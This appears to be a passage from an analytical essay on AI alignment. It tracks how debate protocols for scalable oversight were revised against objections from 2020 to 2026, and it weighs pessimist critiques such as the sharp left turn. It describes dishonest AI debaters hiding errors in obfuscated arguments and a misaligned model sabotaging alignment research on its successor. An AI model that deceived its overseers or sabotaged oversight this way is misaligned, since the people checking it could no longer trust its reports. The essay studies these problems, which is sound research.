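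"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" (2020) describes a problem that the researchers could not fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains an error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the error either. To the judge, the dishonest argument looks much like an honest one that an opponent is attacking without good reason.

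Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number known not to be prime, though nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without learning something about the unknown factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this exact case would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this form. But they found less obvious versions for all the physics questions they were studying.

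Checking steps at random doesn't help much if the argument is fragile. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, ten random checks have a 1% chance of finding it. If at least 100 steps would have to be wrong for the conclusion to be false, ten checks of an argument for a false conclusion would find an error about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges could trust only arguments that were small or robust enough for this kind of search, and they believed that many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

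This objection directly challenges the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so it matters far more than the problems the researchers fixed. It was also only partly new, since Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem several years earlier. Barnes and Christiano added the finding that people could often create it in ordinary debates.

### Revisions from 2023 to 2025

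*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Its debate rules work for debaters with realistic limits and require very little checking by the judge, but only for a narrower class of problems.

The remaining difficulty was that an AI may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow, while the version people can check may be far too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters must then break the problem into parts and explore only a few of them, which brings obfuscated arguments back. The next objection was therefore of the same kind as the one from 2020. The abstract published by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as a dishonest strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest debater to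 solve a far harder problem.

In 2025 the same three researchers introduced prover-estimator debate. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then chooses one for closer examination. The estimator only has to choose probabilities that the prover can't reliably show to be too high or too low, so it no longer has to find an error the prover has hidden.

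This works only if honest arguments are stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument with several independent pieces of evidence may be stable, but a long proof in which every step must be right is not. People familiar with the 2020 problem disagreed about how much of it the new protocol had solved. The protocol could prevent a dishonest prover from benefiting, but some of the original examples involved honest arguments that were unstable.

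Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving also published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), debate-based safety cases connect success in debate to honesty, but they need further assumptions about how developers train and deploy the system. A sketch like this extends the proposal beyond the rules of debate, which gives critics more to object to.

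### The 2026 protocol and its limit

Prover-estimator debate had two other weaknesses. It guaranteed honesty only on average over many questions, and the estimator's winning strategy could depend on the prover's in complicated ways. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed both. In its protocol, honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, provided the argument is stable enough.

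Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, in which case she loses, or choose one of the smaller claims at random for further debate. Suppose the judge will accept a statistical assumption as justified if a majority of the published papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the majority is actually against her, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. If Bob picks a paper at random from those she called supportive, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching a false claim.

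If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support her, one mistake would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues use a number, ρ, to measure this sensitivity. It is about 4 in the two-thirds example and 50 in the 50-of-99 example. If Alice breaks down claims d times before the judge decides, Bob's chance of catching her in a lie is at least:

1 / ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and d = 5, Bob's chance is 1 in 1,024, so about 4,700 repeated debates would catch a false answer 99% of the time. Checking everything would take far more work, because it would mean examining 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, small claims. With ρ = 50, Bob's chance would be about 1 in 300 million.

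Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better for this class of problems if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can learn about only by asking questions. All earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgement this way. This is an objection to any hope of extending such protocols to very fragile arguments, including proofs where every step must be right. It also identifies a specific assumption that researchers could change, namely that human judgement is a black box.

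*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* raises a different kind of objection. Debaters who stay honest and follow the rules may still reveal information that people didn't want revealed, and making lies easier to catch would not solve this.

### Is debate converging?

The table classifies the main objections since 2020 by the broad kind of problem they raise.

| Objection | Kind of problem | Repeat? |
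|---|---|---|
| Debaters can't find errors in obfuscated arguments | Cost of checking | No, unless earlier warnings count |
| Human-checkable arguments are too long to write out | Cost of checking | Yes |
| Prover-estimator debate needs stable arguments | Cost of checking | Yes |
| Prover-estimator debate gives weaker guarantees of honesty | Strength of guarantee | No |
| Protocols that treat judgement as a black box can't efficiently handle fragile arguments | Cost of checking | Yes |
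| Honest debaters may reveal unwanted information | Disclosure | No |

Three of the six objections repeat an earlier type, so type recidivism is 50%. It rises to 67% if we include the warnings from before 2020, because the objection in the first row then also counts as a repeat. It falls to zero if we treat length, stability and the black-box limit as separate types. Six objections are too few for any of these percentages to be very reliable.

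The repeats also reflect who was looking for objections. Irving worked on the 2018, 2023 and 2025 proposals, and Brown-Cohen worked on the 2023 protocol, the 2025 protocol and the one by Li and colleagues. Both approach debate through the theory of computation, so it isn't surprising that most of the objections concern how much work checking takes.

Tracking what each revision changed is more informative than counting objections. Researchers first removed the need for unlimited computing power, then made it possible to explore only part of a long argument, and then strengthened the guarantee. The failures also became less severe in theory. In 2020, a dishonest debater could leave the judge unable to tell a false argument from a true one. Under the 2026 rules, an honest debater with only a fragile argument loses, so the judge should treat the loss as a failure to prove the claim, not as evidence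 that it is false. Irving and colleagues had already argued for this order of priorities: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

This is good evidence of progress on a well-defined theoretical problem. But the protocols still can't handle the fragile arguments that caused trouble in 2020, and nobody has shown how many important questions have stable arguments. The theory also assumes that human answers to the smallest questions are right. If people share a bias, a debater could build an argument from small claims that people consistently misjudge, which is similar to one of the worries from 2018. The proofs also don't show that ordinary training will produce debaters who play the best strategy.

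### When every plan misses the same problem

Pessimists can accept all of this and still think the work addresses the wrong problem. Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reviewed more than ten approaches to alignment and argued that most of them don't address what he considers the central difficulty. He calls it the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly start to work far beyond the situations it was trained in, but its alignment doesn't. He compares this to human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who invented birth control.

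Soares thinks this defeats plans that otherwise look quite different. A tool that reads an AI's knowledge may work until the AI invents concepts the tool can't interpret. Splitting an AI into limited services may leave each one too weak to matter, or put the whole alignment problem inside one of them. Training an AI to be truthful assumes that developers can keep a very capable system aimed at any goal at all. One exception is John Wentworth's work on whether different minds form similar concepts, which Soares thinks does attack the problem, though he doubts it will succeed.

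His fear is "death by problem not assailed". He says he would start to think the odds were good if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas aimed at the problem, even if he doubted each one. Correlation matters a lot here. For example, if a hundred plans each had an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be over 99%. If all of them depended on solving the same problem, and there were a 5% chance that anyone solved it, the chance that any plan worked would be at most 5%.

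Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, has published a list of 43 points explaining why he expects alignment to fail, and he thinks no current plan addresses them. He argues that developers must succeed on their first attempt with an AI capable of killing everyone, because they won't be able to learn from failure. In his view, they have to train such a system under safe conditions and hope that its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. Some problems may not appear in weaker systems, and others may return in stronger systems after developers seem to have fixed them. If he is right, a break-and-patch cycle could seem to converge until developers build the first system capable of killing everyone.

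This is the pessimists' strongest case, and the confounding of objection counts doesn't weaken it. Whether the plans deal with the sharp left turn doesn't depend on how many people were looking for flaws or how many of their findings they published. The same objection could apply to every new proposal while the rate of new objections fell to zero.

The argument depends on whether the sharp left turn will happen and whether Soares has described the plans correctly. He says he has probably misunderstood some of them, and he showed only a few of his imagined conversations to the people in them. But someone who wants to answer him has to dispute the problem or show how a plan deals with it, rather than point out that the field has more critics than it used to.

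### What counts as a valid objection?

If a general worry applies to every proposal, critics can repeat it forever. Rohin Shah raised this problem in the discussion of Paul Christiano's research method. Nobody can fully control what patterns of thought a training process produces or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances, so Shah could always object to the latest algorithm on those grounds.

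Christiano replied that he wanted a story about how something bad happens. He might start with "the algorithm fails and kills you", but he would ask what kind of model the training produced, why it did well in training and why it later caused a disaster. If the details contradicted each other, he would go back. If he became convinced the remaining gaps could be filled, he would accept the story and look for a new algorithm.

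Shah offered a template for such a story. The designers fail to consider some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and the rule fails when that circumstance occurs. Christiano said he would start roughly there, then ask what about the rule and the circumstance led to disaster. He agreed that deciding when a story is detailed enough takes discretion. Shah replied that he didn't think he could reproduce Christiano's judgement.

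Christiano's demand addresses one weakness of general objections. An objection that applies equally to sound and unsound proposals has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can't help anyone choose between them. Concrete details also give the authors something to repair, or show that the objection is mistaken.

A general objection can be true even if it doesn't help us choose between proposals. If two cars have no fuel, neither will go anywhere. Requiring a detailed account of each flaw could also exclude some real ones, because it may be impossible to give such an account for a system nobody has built. Soares partly meets this requirement when he explains how an AI's new concepts could defeat a tool for reading its knowledge, but he doesn't say which concepts or what the AI would do with them.

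### Learning from real systems

Other researchers reply that iteration will answer questions that theory can't. When a bridge falls, engineers use what they learn to design the next one. Developers have already found and corrected bad behaviour in AI models, and a well-aligned model could help people check a successor that is only slightly more capable. On this view, experiments can show whether a theoretical objection matters in practice.

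Debate provides some evidence for this. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments with human and AI judges that compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer. Judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The 2018 paper expressed only a hope that debate would help such judges.

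The experiments provide much less evidence about obfuscated arguments, and some debate researchers think that most studies since 2020 have been too weak to detect the problem. A judge could do well on short questions and still fail on an argument with thousands of steps. Larger experiments with well-informed judges and debaters who deliberately hide errors could show whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, at least for current systems.

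Iteration depends on developers noticing failures and surviving them. A misaligned model that helps build its successor could sabotage the research and pass on its own goals. Each new model might then look fine while the problem got worse. So the two sides disagree mainly about how gradually AI will improve and how many of its failures will be visible.

### Classifying objections before the argument starts

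People's ratings of severity depend on their views about alignment. Someone who agrees with Soares may see obfuscated arguments as a side issue, because a better debate protocol wouldn't help after a sharp left turn, while someone who expects gradual progress may see them as one of the main obstacles. If each used their own ratings to measure progress, each would find support for what they already believed.

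Blind classification would reduce this problem. An editor could remove author names, the proposal's name, the date and any later reply, then ask people with different views to rate each objection by written criteria. Experts would still recognise famous objections, so blinding would work best for new or obscure ones.

The editor should also check whether the raters agree about the objections that matter most. Suppose two raters each sort 50 objections and call 45 repairable and five fatal. They could agree on 40 of the 50 without both calling any one objection fatal. That 80% agreement would be slightly worse than the 82% expected if each had assigned 45 repairable and five fatal labels at random.

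Reviewers could also settle the categories before a review begins. The authors would say which claims are essential to their proposal, and the reviewers would agree what evidence would defeat each one. They could keep a separate list of unresolved problems, as the nuclear regulator did with NuScale's 29 hardest issues, and leave old objections on it until somebody answered them.

Under such a rule, debate's proposers would have listed in 2018 the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and the obfuscated arguments of 2020 would have counted as fatal to the general version of the proposal. The later protocols keep the two debaters and the judge but limit the arguments the debaters can use, and people could reasonably disagree about whether that is the same proposal. The proposers would need to say in advance how much they could narrow it before it became a new one.
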